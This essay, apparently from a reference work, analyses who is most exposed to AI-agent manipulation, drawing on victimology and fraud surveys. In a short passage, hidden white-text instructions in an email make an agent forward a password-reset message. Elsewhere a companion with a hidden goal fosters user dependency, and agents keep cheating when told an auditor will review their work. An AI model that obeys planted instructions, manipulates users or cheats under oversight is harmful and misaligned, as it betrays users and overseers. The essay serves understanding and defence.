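# Which users are most exposed to manipulation by autonomous AI agents

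## What does it mean to be exposed to manipulation by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, by conversing or by using tools and accounts. It can correspond with someone for weeks, read a user's email, browse the web and spend money. It can also do harm when a fraudster runs it to deceive strangers, when a business offers it to customers and it appears to work for them but works for the business, or when an outsider takes over someone else's agent.

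Victimologists, who study who becomes a victim and why, have worked on earlier versions of the question of who is most exposed to these harms since the 1940s. Much of their work has gone into separating the different meanings of "exposed". For example, someone who constantly meets offenders but rarely falls for anything is more exposed than someone who meets few but loses everything to the first, if exposure means contact with offenders, but less exposed if it means the resulting harm.

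### Agents and manipulation

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used products but declined to pick a definition. They used four working criteria instead: the system operates with little oversight, breaks a high-level goal into smaller ones, changes its environment through tools, and handles loosely specified tasks. In practice, they looked for write access to a computer and at least three tool calls without help. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, adds memory that persists between sessions and excludes chatbots, which lack both the memory and the tools.

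The study of manipulation has to count conversation as action, even when an AI system uses no tools. A companion app that talks to a lonely person every night for a year may never call a tool, yet it can pursue a goal, such as keeping the person subscribed, over hundreds of sentences. Tools let an agent cause harm without any further decision by the user. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of a language model that can describe an investment strategy and an agent that can also carry out the trades. An agent's delegated authority is the accounts, data and spending power that a user lets it use.

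*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request. By that definition, when a fraudster's agent phones someone, the user is the fraudster, not the person called. Any account of who is exposed should still include the people called, many of whom will not know they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues found that most of their 30 products do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Those are mainstream commercial products, and fraudsters have even less reason to disclose it. A survey that asked people whether an AI agent had tried to deceive them would therefore probably miss many of the attempts.

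Manipulation is influence that steers a person by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, instead of giving reasons the person could weigh. Most recent definitions are similar. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, an article on digital ethics, describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets weak points in how people decide, and counts losing autonomy as a deeper harm than losing money. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates. Coercion differs from both because it removes a person's acceptable alternatives.

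Manipulation is hard to spot because an agent can use the same words for different goals, and the person cannot see which goal it is pursuing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may serve that person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule.

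Philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden. Some argue that it can be open if the influencer is careless about whether the other person has good reasons to go along. An AI companion that begs its user not to log off conceals little, but most people would call the begging manipulative, and it counts under the definition above because of the "or". *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and personal targeting as separate features, not all of which need be present. It also treats whether a given instance of manipulation is wrong as a separate question, since a hidden nudge can benefit the person nudged. What follows concerns harmful manipulation.

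### Three routes to harm

A **scam agent** is an AI agent that a fraudster runs to find, contact and deceive victims. Suppose a fraudster gives an agent a list of phone numbers and tells it to get people to move their savings. The agent texts a retired teacher, poses as her bank's security department, patiently answers her questions for two days and then gives her the number of a "safe" account.

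An assistant or companion can have a **hidden goal**, meaning an aim that the business deploying it has set and that the user cannot see. Shen and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. If the hidden goal is to make the user dependent on the chatbot, it might present itself as the only place to turn and give the user's introversion as the reason. Many people could have this conversation, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number who report using AI companion services in the tens of millions.

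A **compromised agent** is a user's own agent that a third party has turned against the user. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox. One email contains white text on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address, and the agent does so. This technique, called prompt injection, works by deceiving the agent, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the user, who may not even be present.

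*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives a similar list with four entries, because it separates agents that steer their users from advertisers, platforms and developers that shape an agent's behaviour through contracts and default settings. For the victim, both usually mean an assistant that serves someone else's aim, so the category of hidden goals can cover both.

### What victimologists mean by exposure

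In the 1970s, large surveys of crime victims gave criminologists detailed data on who suffered which crimes. In the United States, young people, men, the poor, Black people, single people and city-dwellers reported more personal crime than others. Michael Hindelang, Michael Gottfredson and James Garofalo offered an explanation in their 1978 book *Victims of Personal Crime*, and Gottfredson restated it in the National Institute of Justice's *Victims of Crime* (1981). They argued that age, sex, income and marital status shape what others expect of people and what choices they have. People adapt by settling into a lifestyle, meaning their routine daily activities at work, school and leisure. Lifestyle determines exposure to crime because it determines where people are, when and with whom, and crime is concentrated in certain places, hours and company. On this view, 19-year-olds are in more danger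 because they go out at night, not because of their age itself.

This is lifestyle-exposure theory, to which Gottfredson added a distinction that is useful for software. Absolute exposure is whatever a crime logically requires. For example, nobody could steal a car in the 18th century. Probabilistic exposure covers the differences in opportunity among people to whom the crime could happen. A user who has never connected an agent to a bank account has no absolute exposure to an attacker emptying the account through the agent. Two users who have both connected one may still differ greatly in probabilistic exposure, depending on what their agents read.

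A crime requires more than crossing paths with an offender. In *Toward a Theory of Personal Criminal Victimization*, Hindelang, Gottfredson and Garofalo (1980) also considered whether the offender sees the person as an appropriate target and is willing and able to use force or stealth, and whether the circumstances favour the attempt. They wrote that traits such as convenience, desirability and apparent vulnerability make a target appropriate.

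Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson reached a similar position in 1979 while trying to explain why crime in the United States had risen steeply after the Second World War even as the country grew richer. Their routine activity theory takes the inclination to commit crime as given and looks at opportunity. A predatory crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian to coincide in time and space. A guardian is anyone or anything whose presence can stop the attempt from succeeding, usually a neighbour, co-worker or doorman rather than a police officer. As Americans spent more time away from home, offenders more often came across targets with no guardian around, so crime could rise without any change in people's motives.

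Routine activity theorists prefer the word "target" to "victim" because the target of a crime and its victim can be different. When a burglar takes a television from an empty house, the television is the target, and its owner matters mainly as an absent guardian. The theorists judge a target's suitability by its value to the offender, its inertia (whatever makes it hard to carry off, such as weight), its visibility (whether offenders know about it), and access (whether they can get to it).

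Both theories explain crime between strangers better than crime between people who know each other. Richard Sparks, another contributor to the National Institute of Justice volume, objected that time spent near each other hardly explains violence between husband and wife. Finkelhor and Asdigian (1996), in *Risk Factors for Youth Victimization*, built an alternative from such cases, called target congruence. It holds that some people suffer more crime because their characteristics fit an offender's needs, motives or reactions, whatever their routines. The fit can come from vulnerability, such as physical weakness or psychological distress; from gratifiability, which means having something the offender wants; or from antagonism, where a behaviour or group identity provokes hostility. In a survey of 2,000 people aged 10 to 16, these traits helped predict sexual assault, assault by parents and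 assault by people outside the family, beyond what lifestyle predicted. Later researchers applied the approach online, for instance to cyberstalking in *Testing the Target Congruence Approach*.

### When the offender or the target is software

None of these theorists had software in mind, and each term needs some translation.

In a scam, the motivated offender is the fraudster, who supplies the motive while the agent does the work. When an agent has a hidden goal, the offender is the business behind it, which may be breaking no law. When an agent has been compromised, the offender is whoever planted the instructions. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as social entities in their own right, because interactions between agents can cause harm that no human intended. That may be correct, but an estimate of exposure does not have to settle the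 question. Cohen and Felson took motive as given, so their scheme works equally well whether the motive is a fraudster's greed or an instruction in a configuration file.

The idea of convergence "in time and space" needs more revision. Albert Reiss, a sociologist at the workshop behind the National Institute of Justice volume, pointed out that offender and victim do not always move around until they meet. Sometimes one stays put and the other comes, and sometimes both stay put and the harm moves. The last case describes a scam agent well, because the fraudster and the retired teacher never leave home. Exposure then means how often a person's routines bring manipulative messages to their phone or inbox. With an AI companion that has a hidden goal, the user's exposure is more like that of Sparks's married couple. The user chooses to return to the same source of harm every evening, so hours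 of conversation measure exposure better than the number of contacts.

Lifestyle-exposure theory still applies when an agent is compromised, but the user's exposure depends on the agent's routines, which are determined by software settings. Even a very cautious user may have an agent that reads hundreds of web pages and every incoming email on their behalf.

The four criteria of suitability carry over fairly well. For someone running a scam agent, a person's value is the money or credentials the agent could obtain. Public profiles and leaked contact lists make the person visible, and a phone that accepts calls from strangers gives access. Inertia hardly matters, because a bank transfer has no physical weight. For someone trying to hijack a user's agent, value is the authority the user has delegated to it, and access depends on whether it reads text that strangers can write. Visibility matters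 less, since an attacker can plant instructions on a web page and wait for an agent to read them. As with a television stolen in a burglary, the attacker acts on the agent, while the owner who bears the loss may be elsewhere.

Target congruence applies best to AI companions. Loneliness makes users vulnerable, in Finkelhor and Asdigian's sense, and their willingness to pay for company makes them gratifying to a business that sells it. Antagonism matters little in financial fraud, but it could matter if someone used an agent to harass people.

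Guardianship is the least clearly defined concept in existing research. *Cybercrime Victimization Among Young Adult Males Aged 18–20* (2026) counts four things as absent guardianship: the end of parental oversight at 18, weak security habits, little use of privacy settings, and poor self-regulation. Parents are guardians in Cohen and Felson's sense, but self-regulation is a different thing, and including it makes it impossible to tell whether a person needed a protector or better judgement. It is clearer to reserve "capable guardian" for another person, an institution or a device, and to treat the victim's own mental processes as part of susceptibility, the chance that a person complies once an attempt arrives. A daughter who asks about a strange transfer is a guardian, and so is a bank that holds it for a day. A friend who contradicts what an AI companion said may also be a guardian against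 its influence. *A study of general reaction-advection-diffusion equations* (2025), a mathematical treatment of routine activity theory, likewise treats anyone who challenges a rumour as a guardian.

In the original theory, a guardian's presence is often enough, because an offender notices the neighbour and leaves. Software may not react that way. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Ozer and Nti told AI agents in writing that an auditor would review their file changes. This had only weak effects on how much the agents cheated. Cheating on an assigned task is very different from defrauding a pensioner, and the fraudster behind a scam agent can still fear arrest. But the result suggests that being seen to watch may do little to deter software, so a guardian should expect to have to block the attempt.

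### Expected loss

With the terms apart, a simple formula can put them back together. For each route, a person's expected loss over a year is:

**attempts met × chance of complying × chance that nobody stops it × unrecovered loss**

The person's total is the sum across scam agents, agents with hidden goals, and compromised agents. The number of attempts the person encounters measures exposure, the chance that they comply measures susceptibility, and the chance that nobody stops the attempt measures missing guardianship. Severity is the loss the victim cannot recover. Target suitability has no separate term but affects the others, mostly by attracting more attempts.

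The table works the formula for scam agents alone, with invented figures for two imaginary people.

| | Retired person | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts met in a year | 50 | 200 |
| Chance of complying with each | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that someone stops it | 30% | 30% |
| Unrecovered loss each time | $20,000 | $400 |
| Expected victimisations in a year | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Expected loss in a year | $1,400 | $280 |

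The retired person complies 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 times a year on average. Nobody intervenes in 70% of those cases, which leaves 0.07 victimisations a year, or about one every 14 years, and an average yearly loss of 0.07 × $20,000 = $1,400. The student complies once a year on average, which leads to 0.7 victimisations and a loss of $280. If the attempts are independent, the student has about a 50% chance of at least one victimisation during the year, compared with 7% for the retired person.

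So the student is ten times as exposed by number of victimisations, and the retired person is five times as exposed by expected dollar loss. The student can again be the more exposed of the two when losses are measured as a share of savings. If the student has $800 in the bank and the retired person has $400,000, the student's expected loss is 35% of their savings, while the retired person's is about a third of one percent. All three rankings are correct, and writers who name "the most vulnerable group" in a headline have usually picked one of them without saying so.

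The formula fits some routes better than others. When an agent is compromised, the chance of complying depends mostly on how often the agent follows planted instructions, so a user gains little from being sharp-witted unless the agent stops to ask. The formula also fits companions poorly, because it is unclear where one attempt ends and the next begins. Albert Biderman, another of the institute's contributors, raised this problem about extortion and persecution, which he saw as continuing states that a count of incidents captures badly. He proposed measuring how prevalent they are over time. The same approach would suit a user who has grown dependent on an app over eight months. That user may lose friendships or health, which can't be added to losses in dollars.

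A more serious weakness is that the factors are not independent, although multiplying them makes them look so. Offenders direct more attempts at people who yield more money. In the invented example, each attempt on the retired person yields $28 on average, and each attempt on the student $1.40. If a fraudster noticed this and moved 100 of the student's 200 attempts to the retired person, the retired person's expected loss would triple to $4,200, even though neither person had become more gullible.

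The factors also vary together within a group, which makes group averages misleading. Suppose that half of all retired people meet 90 attempts a year and comply with 0.38% of them, while the other half meet 10 and comply with 0.02%. The averages are still 50 attempts and 0.2%, but expected victimisations are 0.12 per person instead of 0.07, and expected losses are about $2,400 instead of $1,400. Nearly all of the victimisations and losses fall on the first half.

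Conventional crime is clustered in this way. In surveys of 26 American cities, Hindelang and colleagues found far more repeat victims than would be expected if everyone faced the same risk. A later analysis of burglary and personal crime in the five largest cities fitted a model in which risk differs between people but stays constant for each person over time. These surveys provide no direct evidence about fraud, let alone manipulation by AI agents. If the pattern holds there too, the average risk for "retired people" or "students" describes relatively few people in either group.

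## What predicts who is defrauded?

A fraudster, unlike a burglar, needs the victim to cooperate by sending money or reading out a password. Criminologists developed lifestyle-exposure theory and routine activity theory mainly for crimes like burglary and robbery, so the two theories explain who encounters an offender much better than who then complies. Fraud researchers have had to measure both exposure and compliance. Most of their data come from frauds carried out by humans, so the results are a baseline for scams run by AI agents and may not carry over.

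### Being targeted and losing money

*Low Self-Control, Routine Activities, and Fraud Victimization* (Holtfreter, Reisig and Pratt, 2008) used 922 complete responses from a telephone survey of Florida adults in 2004 and 2005 to model first whom fraudsters targeted and then which of those people fell for the fraud. Each additional way people bought things remotely, such as by mail order, phone or online, was associated with 61% higher odds of being targeted. Low self-control, roughly a habit of taking quick rewards without weighing later consequences, was not associated with being targeted. But among people who were targeted, each additional marker of low self-control was associated with 302% higher odds of falling for the fraud.

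Those percentages are increases in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the increases in probability are smaller. For someone with a 15% chance of being targeted, 61% higher odds means a chance of about 22%. If one targeted person in ten falls for an attempt, 302% higher odds would make it about three in ten. That is still a big effect, but it probably rests on few people, since only 15.2% of the respondents, or about 140, reported being targets of consumer fraud in the previous year.

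Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig (2010), in *Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting*, used the same survey but looked only at internet fraud. Younger and better-educated people were targeted more often. These differences disappeared after controlling for hours spent online and whether people bought from websites, as lifestyle-exposure theory predicts. People who bought from websites had 290% higher odds of being targeted online. The numbers here are smaller still, because 3% of 922 is about 28 people.

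The *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) gives more recent figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which collects reports from people who lost money and from people who only spotted an attempt. In 2024, 38% of the 2.6 million fraud reports mentioned a loss, but the share varied widely by type of fraud. Imposter scams, in which the fraudster poses as an official, a company, a relative or a lover, led to 846,000 reports, of which 22% (about 186,000) involved a loss. Online shopping fraud led to less than half as many reports, 383,000, but more people reported losing money to it, because 76% of those reports (about 290,000) involved a loss. The median loss was $800 for imposter scams and $130 for online shopping fraud.

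The contact method matters just as much. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* reproduces the FTC's figures for 2025 by contact method, and the FTC has published each method's share of the reports in which someone lost money.

| How contact began | All reports | Share of loss reports | Total reported loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 411,424 | 7% | $639 million | $1,000 |
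| Email | 361,081 | 10% | $569 million | $415 |
| Phone call | 290,427 | 11% | $1,108 million | $1,835 |
| Website or app | 221,923 | 31% | $1,116 million | $169 |
| Social media | 197,776 | 28% | $2,053 million | $300 |

Texts rank first by number of reports and second to last by total loss. Based on these figures, a report about social media was about eight times as likely to involve a loss as a report about a text. The low median loss for social media combines two quite different kinds of fraud. More than 40% of the people who lost money on social media had ordered something from an advertisement, usually for a modest sum, while investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of the losses.

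Some of this gap comes from differences in who files a report. Most people who get a text about an unpaid toll on a road they have never driven can tell it is a scam, and some of them report it. A fake shop's advertisement looks like any other, so people who scroll past never learn that someone tried to defraud them, and only the buyers complain. This makes the channel look more successful per attempt than it is. The Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects scam reports from the public, similarly warns that the share of people filing reports who encountered a scam need not match the share of the population that scammers targeted (BBB, 2026).

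Few victims report fraud. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. In the Netherlands, *Fraud studies into victimization and prevention* (2024), a doctoral thesis, found that victims reported about 11.8% of incidents to the police, and more often when they had lost more. Complaint data therefore overrepresent frauds with large losses. Although the data are useful for comparing channels, they are a poor basis for estimating anyone's risk, so the studies below use surveys.

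### Which routines matter

Routine activity theory predicts that people suffer more crime when they are valuable, visible and accessible targets without guardians. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) tested all four elements on 9,161 people and six cybercrimes. Visibility clearly played a role. Results varied for accessibility and personal guardianship. Value and technical guardianship, which covers protective software, had almost no effect.

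The result for value makes more sense if online offenders, unlike burglars, don't choose their targets in advance. When a million messages cost little more than a thousand, a fraudster can send them to everyone and pursue whoever replies. Wealth would then affect how much a victim loses but have little effect on who becomes a victim.

The largest survey with full results is Whitty (2019), *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood*, which questioned 11,780 British adults who had all encountered an online scam. Of these, 1,057 (9%) had lost money to one. The survey measured online habits on two scales, one for messaging, posting and streaming and the other for shopping and banking. With personality, age and education held constant, a one-unit difference on the first scale (roughly a standard deviation) was associated with 31% higher odds of having lost money, and a one-unit difference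 on the second with 14% higher odds. Since everyone in the sample had encountered at least one scam, habits like these presumably matter because they affect how many scams people encounter and what kind.

US postal inspectors intercept envelopes on their way to known fraudsters and return the money. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (2024), DeLiema, Gao and colleagues wrote to the return addresses and got usable answers from 823 people aged 60 or over. One scale measured how often people read all their mail, entered sweepstakes, answered unknown callers and stayed on the line with telemarketers. Each additional point on this four-point scale was associated with 44% more frauds in the past year. Buying both lottery tickets and scratch cards, compared with buying neither, was associated with 50% more.

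More time online, however, was associated with fewer incidents, about 14% fewer per point. DeLiema and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the result reflects their sample, which consists of people whom fraudsters had reached by post. That seems right, because hours online measure exposure to online fraudsters, and someone who spends the afternoon on a tablet may pay less attention to sweepstakes letters.

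Other surveys also suggest that exposure depends on the particular online activity and the type of crime, so overall internet use predicts it only crudely. Kristiansen and Jensen (2023), in *Victimization in online gaming related trade scams*, found that young Danes who used trading sites had a higher risk of being cheated in trades of video-game items. In a survey of 1,206 Virginia households, *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization* found overall support for routine activity theory, but particular internet activities predicted particular frauds better than others. Huber, Pospisil and colleagues (2025), in *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization*, found that demographics and guardianship differed among Austrian victims of financial, data and personal cybercrime.

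### Do offender and victim still meet online?

Routine activity theory relies on offenders and targets converging at particular places and times. Yar's (2005) main objection to applying it to cybercrime was that the internet has little of this structure. Every site is about as far away as every other, sites appear and vanish, and people are online around the clock. Yar concluded that some of the theory's concepts carry over to cybercrime, but that the differences between virtual and physical settings limit its use. If everyone with a connection is equally close to every offender at all times, convergence can't explain why only some become victims.

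Defenders answer that the internet does have places. *Environmental criminology and cybercrime* (2020) calls them "cyber places", digital settings where people interact and which shape the opportunities there. Examples include dating apps and marketplaces for second-hand phones. Offenders and targets converge in such a setting when both use it and no guardian is present, however far apart they live.

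The surveys mostly favour the defenders here. Whether a young Dane used trading sites and whether a Floridian bought from websites both helped predict who was defrauded, which would not happen if all internet users were equally close to all offenders. Yar's point about time holds up better. A burglar has to arrive while the house is empty, but a fraudulent email can sit in an inbox until its recipient is tired or in a hurry. Measuring when people are online seems to have added little in these surveys.

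*A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) was written to consolidate research that had produced inconsistent findings on the theory. Some of the inconsistency may arise because researchers use general measures, such as hours online, for crimes that happen in specific places. The theory could also be weak, and the studies so far don't rule that out.

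AI may revive Yar's objection in a different form. Dzuba (2025) argues in the literature review *Artificial intelligence in social engineering* that automated research on targets expands the range of potential victims, because finding and approaching each one takes so little effort. If attempts eventually reached everyone through every channel, exposure would no longer distinguish victims from other people, and who is defrauded would depend mostly on who complies.

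### Self-control and impulsiveness

Routine activity theory has no variable for whether a target complies with a fraudster, so researchers have borrowed the concept of low self-control, which criminologists first used to explain why people commit crimes. They reason that an impulsive person will answer an urgent message before checking it.

Other studies have found results similar to Florida's. *Willing to be scammed*, a doctoral thesis on internet scams, found that self-control was the strongest overall predictor of compliance at every scam stage it examined. The Dutch thesis names self-control as one of four key predictors of fraud victimisation, along with a lack of knowledge about fraud, an immigration background and internet use. Its survey found that 16% of people aged 16 and over experienced fraud in 2020. According to the University of Twente's *One in six Dutch citizens falls victim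 to fraudsters*, the researchers asked a representative panel of 2,864 people about twelve kinds of fraud. In China, *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud* found that impulsive and trusting people were more likely to be victims.

Whitty's survey used a questionnaire that splits impulsiveness into four traits. People who scored higher on urgency (a tendency to act rashly when emotions run high) or sensation seeking had higher odds of having lost money. Each extra point on the urgency scale, which runs from 12 to 48, went with 4.6% higher odds, so a ten-point difference means about 57% higher odds. A ten-point difference in sensation seeking means about 36% higher odds. Lack of perseverance had no clear effect.

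The fourth trait, lack of premeditation, had the opposite association from the one expected. People who usually think before they act were slightly more likely to have lost money. Whitty suggests that such people may not notice the control someone else has over them, and that time spent thinking does not in itself protect them. Someone who spends two weeks studying the charts on a fake investment platform has thought before acting. "Low self-control" is therefore too broad a label for what goes wrong, at least in online fraud. The danger seems to lie in acting while excited or frightened, states that fraudsters try to produce.

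In the Florida data, self-control affected whether people complied with fraudsters but not whether they were targeted. Whitty's British figures make this division less clear, because people who scored high on urgency and sensation seeking also did more of the messaging and posting associated with being defrauded. Impulsive people may therefore encounter more fraud attempts as well as fall for more of them. The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, since the Florida survey measured contact with fraudsters and Whitty's measured habits that probably lead to it.

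In earlier work on romance fraud, she and Tom Buchanan had found that people who idealise romantic partners were more likely to fall for a fake one. She had also proposed that some victims become addicted to the scam, with its daily messages and highs and lows, so the 2019 survey included a 32-point measure of addictive disposition. Each point went with 6.6% higher odds of being defrauded, and ten points with nearly double the odds. This is consistent with her proposal but does not establish it, because the scale measures a general disposition, not what victims felt during a scam.

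The recent study *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* compared defrauded students with people who had not lost money. A one-unit increase in gullibility was associated with 2.57 times the odds of being a victim, and a one-unit increase in truth-seeking with roughly half the odds. Self-control no longer predicted who was defrauded once the analysis included those two traits. Poor self-control may make people easier to defraud by making them more gullible, in which case adjusting for gullibility would hide its effect. People who have recently lost money to a stranger on the phone also have a new reason to describe themselves as gullible, so their answers may partly be a result of the fraud.

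### Loneliness, money trouble and bad luck

The same problem of timing affects the research on circumstances, where it is more serious, because circumstances change faster than character.

Loneliness was one of the strongest predictors of fraud in the postal study by DeLiema and colleagues. They averaged three questions about feeling left out, isolated and short of companionship into a score from 1 to 3, and each additional point was associated with 46% more incidents in the past year. Living alone made no difference. People who doubted they could find $2,000 for an emergency reported 30% more incidents than those who thought they could. Each additional point on a five-point scale of willingness to take financial risks was associated with 14% more. By this model, someone who often feels lonely and doubts they could find the $2,000 would report about 2.8 times as many frauds as someone who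 rarely feels lonely and thinks they could.

Everyone in this sample came from a household that had paid a fraudster at least once. Without a comparison group of people who never responded to a scam, the sample can show which of them are defrauded often, but not who is defrauded in the first place. On that question, DeLiema and colleagues cite earlier studies. In one, people with little or no access to emergency funds were more likely to lose money to fake jobs, grants, loans, lotteries and investments. In another, lonely people were more likely to engage with a fraudster's offer, though engaging is only a step towards paying.

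In the Chinese study, people who had recently been through more negative life events were more likely to be victims of online fraud, and people with more social support were less likely. A bereavement or an illness can leave someone distracted, short of money and isolated at once, so these events may increase the risk of fraud by causing those conditions.

A decent explanation for all this is that many frauds offer a remedy for whatever the victim lacks, such as a prize for someone in debt or a devoted correspondent for someone lonely. Finkelhor and Asdigian's idea of target congruence, in which a person's needs fit what the offender is after, describes this better than routines do. It also implies that loneliness matters a lot for romance fraud and very little for a fake notice from the tax office. DeLiema and colleagues say that nobody yet knows if this is true, and that frauds based on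 threats need separate study.

The surveys don't show whether loneliness and poverty came before the fraud or resulted from it. A person who lost $5,000 in March may well be unable to find $2,000 in August, and shame about a fraud can drive people away from their friends. Fraud is not a plausible cause of some life events, such as a parent's death, although lost jobs and broken marriages are less clear. A survey that measured loneliness and savings first and counted frauds afterwards would help a great deal. The 46% and the 30% are probably too high as estimates of what loneliness and poverty cause, but nobody can yet say by how much.

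### People who noticed in time

*In their own words* (2023) compared fraud victims with near-victims, people who encountered a fraud but got out before losing anything. It asked both groups how they had tried to detect the deception. Knowing about fraud beforehand was the best protection. Most of the other strategies, including choosing a safer way to pay and not going along with the fraud, were associated with a *higher* likelihood of having lost money.

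In Whitty's survey, people who read consumer advice sites, such as pages of fraud alerts, more frequently were also more likely to have been defrauded. Their odds of being victims rose by 23% for each step on a five-step scale. Repeat victims read such sites more than one-off victims did. Whitty concluded that the sites may be worse than useless.

That conclusion is too strong. Whitty asked repeat victims about their habits in the six months before their *latest* scam, so they could have started reading advice because of an earlier one. An earlier scam can't explain the difference between one-off victims and people who had never lost money, since she asked one-off victims about the months before their only scam, but worried people, or people who take more chances online, may read more advice. Reading a general warning about fraud is also very different from recognising a particular fraud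 on the screen.

The near-victim study probably overstates how much knowing about specific frauds protects people. Those who saw through a scam will tend to say they knew about that kind of scam, while victims are unlikely to say so even if they did. Such knowledge probably still helps, and the Dutch thesis provides some independent support for this because it also finds knowledge to be protective.

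### Repeat victims

Surveys of conventional crime show far more repeat victims than chance would produce, and fraud follows the same pattern. Of Whitty's 1,057 victims, 329 (31%) had fallen for more than one scam. (Her article gives 45% because it divides repeat victims by one-off victims instead of by all victims.) If everyone in her sample had faced the same constant risk, a victimisation rate of 9% would have made about 5% of victims repeat victims, less than a sixth of the actual share.

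The postal records show more extreme repeat victimization. Inspectors' scans of intercepted envelopes yielded 16,903 usable addresses over 17 months, but only 2,857 remained after DeLiema and colleagues removed duplicates. The average household had sent about six payments, counting only those the inspectors caught. In the follow-up survey, respondents reported an average of 7.6 frauds in the past year, even though about a third reported none. Some of that third may have forgotten, felt ashamed, or lived with the person who had sent the money.

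Criminologists have two broad explanations for why some people are defrauded more than once. One is that people differ in lasting traits, and the traits that led to the first fraud also lead to the second. The other is that the first fraud itself raises the risk of another. Victim counts alone can't show which is correct. Whitty's totals are roughly what we would expect if 18% of people carried all the risk, but also if everyone started with the same 9% risk and each victim then had a 31% chance of falling for another fraud.

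If lasting traits were responsible, repeat victims should show them more strongly than one-off victims. In Whitty's survey, repeat victims scored only slightly higher on urgency and sensation seeking, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In the postal study, however, loneliness and risk-taking were associated with being defrauded more often. Both explanations are probably partly true, and their relative importance may differ between a British internet panel and elderly Americans who answer sweepstakes letters.

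The second explanation has a well-known mechanism. Fraudsters buy and sell lists of people who have already paid, known as "sucker lists". A past payment tells a fraudster that the person had money, was reachable, and complied, which is better evidence than any personality test could provide. Some offenders return with a fraud built on the last one. The FTC describes people who lost money on fake investment platforms and then lost more to scammers who offered to recover it for a fee. Neither Whitty's survey nor the postal study could trace whether the second fraudster had got the victim's name from the first, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the 31% comes from lists.

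### Is "suitable target" a circular explanation?

Routine activity theory doesn't predict who will be defrauded, because it can explain any outcome after the fact. Suppose a man loses his savings to someone he met on a dating app. Under the theory, he was a suitable target because he had savings and the fraudster could reach him, and there was no capable guardian because nobody stopped the transfer. If his bank had blocked the payment, the bank would have counted as a capable guardian.

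Steinmetz (2025) argues in *Routine Activities Theory* that the features a target must have are potentially tautological, because they merely describe what a target is. He says the same of guardians. If a defender of the theory instead defines suitability by what the offender perceives, he argues, the theory becomes indistinguishable from rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh what they might gain against what they might lose, or from deterrence theory, in which fear of punishment holds them back. He also finds the original theory vague about which routines matter and how social change alters them.

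The fraud surveys partly avoid this circularity because they measure suitability by things a researcher can record whether or not a fraud takes place, such as savings, lottery tickets or hours online. Their predictions can therefore be wrong, and sometimes are. Leukfeldt and Yar found almost no relationship between a target's value and being defrauded, and DeLiema and colleagues found that the relationship with time online ran in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

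Still, those failures have done little to discredit the theory, which supports Steinmetz's complaint about vagueness. Researchers can usually explain a failure by pointing to the sample. They also put similar variables into different categories. Holtfreter and colleagues treat remote shopping as a routine that exposes people to fraudsters, while DeLiema and colleagues count answering unknown callers towards the suitability of the target. With categories this flexible, researchers can interpret almost any correlation as support for the theory.

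Steinmetz still regards the theory as an extremely useful descriptive framework, but would like criminologists to call it an "approach" again, as its founders did, and to stop treating it as a complete explanation. Others try to make the concepts measurable for one crime at a time. *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments* used interviews with security experts to find concrete measures for data theft from organisations, and separated how thieves select a target from what they decide during the attack. Both responses seem sensible. The formula for expected loss needs only an approach, since it identifies the quantities to measure and surveys can then show who scores high on them.

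### How strong the predictors are

Impulsiveness is the personal trait that most consistently predicts who is defrauded. It predicts victimisation in Florida, Britain, the Netherlands and China, and the one study that found no independent effect had adjusted for gullibility, which may be part of the same trait. Channel-specific routines also predict victimisation well, provided that the routine matches the fraud. Fewer studies support loneliness and money trouble as predictors, and those studies can't show what caused what. Having been defrauded before may be the best single predictor, though surveys that count past frauds have not tested whether they predict future ones.

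Demographics are poor predictors of who is defrauded. In Whitty's survey, each step up in education was associated with 18% higher odds of having lost money, while in the Chinese study less educated people were at greater risk. In Florida, better educated people were targeted more often, but only because of what they did online. In the postal study, education made no difference. The results for age are no more consistent.

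Even the better predictors leave most of the variation unexplained. DeLiema and colleagues' full model accounts for 23% of the variation in how often people were defrauded, measured on a logarithmic scale. Whitty's model, which uses eight personal characteristics and three measures of online behaviour, scores 0.125 on a roughly similar scale from 0 to 1. In her sample, the average chance of having lost money to an online scam was 9%. Compared with someone at that average, a person who scored ten points higher on urgency, ten points higher on sensation seeking and five points higher on addictive disposition would have a chance of about 23%. Even among people with that higher risk, more than three-quarters had never lost money to an online scam.

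Better questionnaires might narrow the gap somewhat, but a good part of it is probably due to timing. A text about a missed delivery works best on someone who is waiting for a parcel, which personality scales don't record.

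## Are older people the most exposed?

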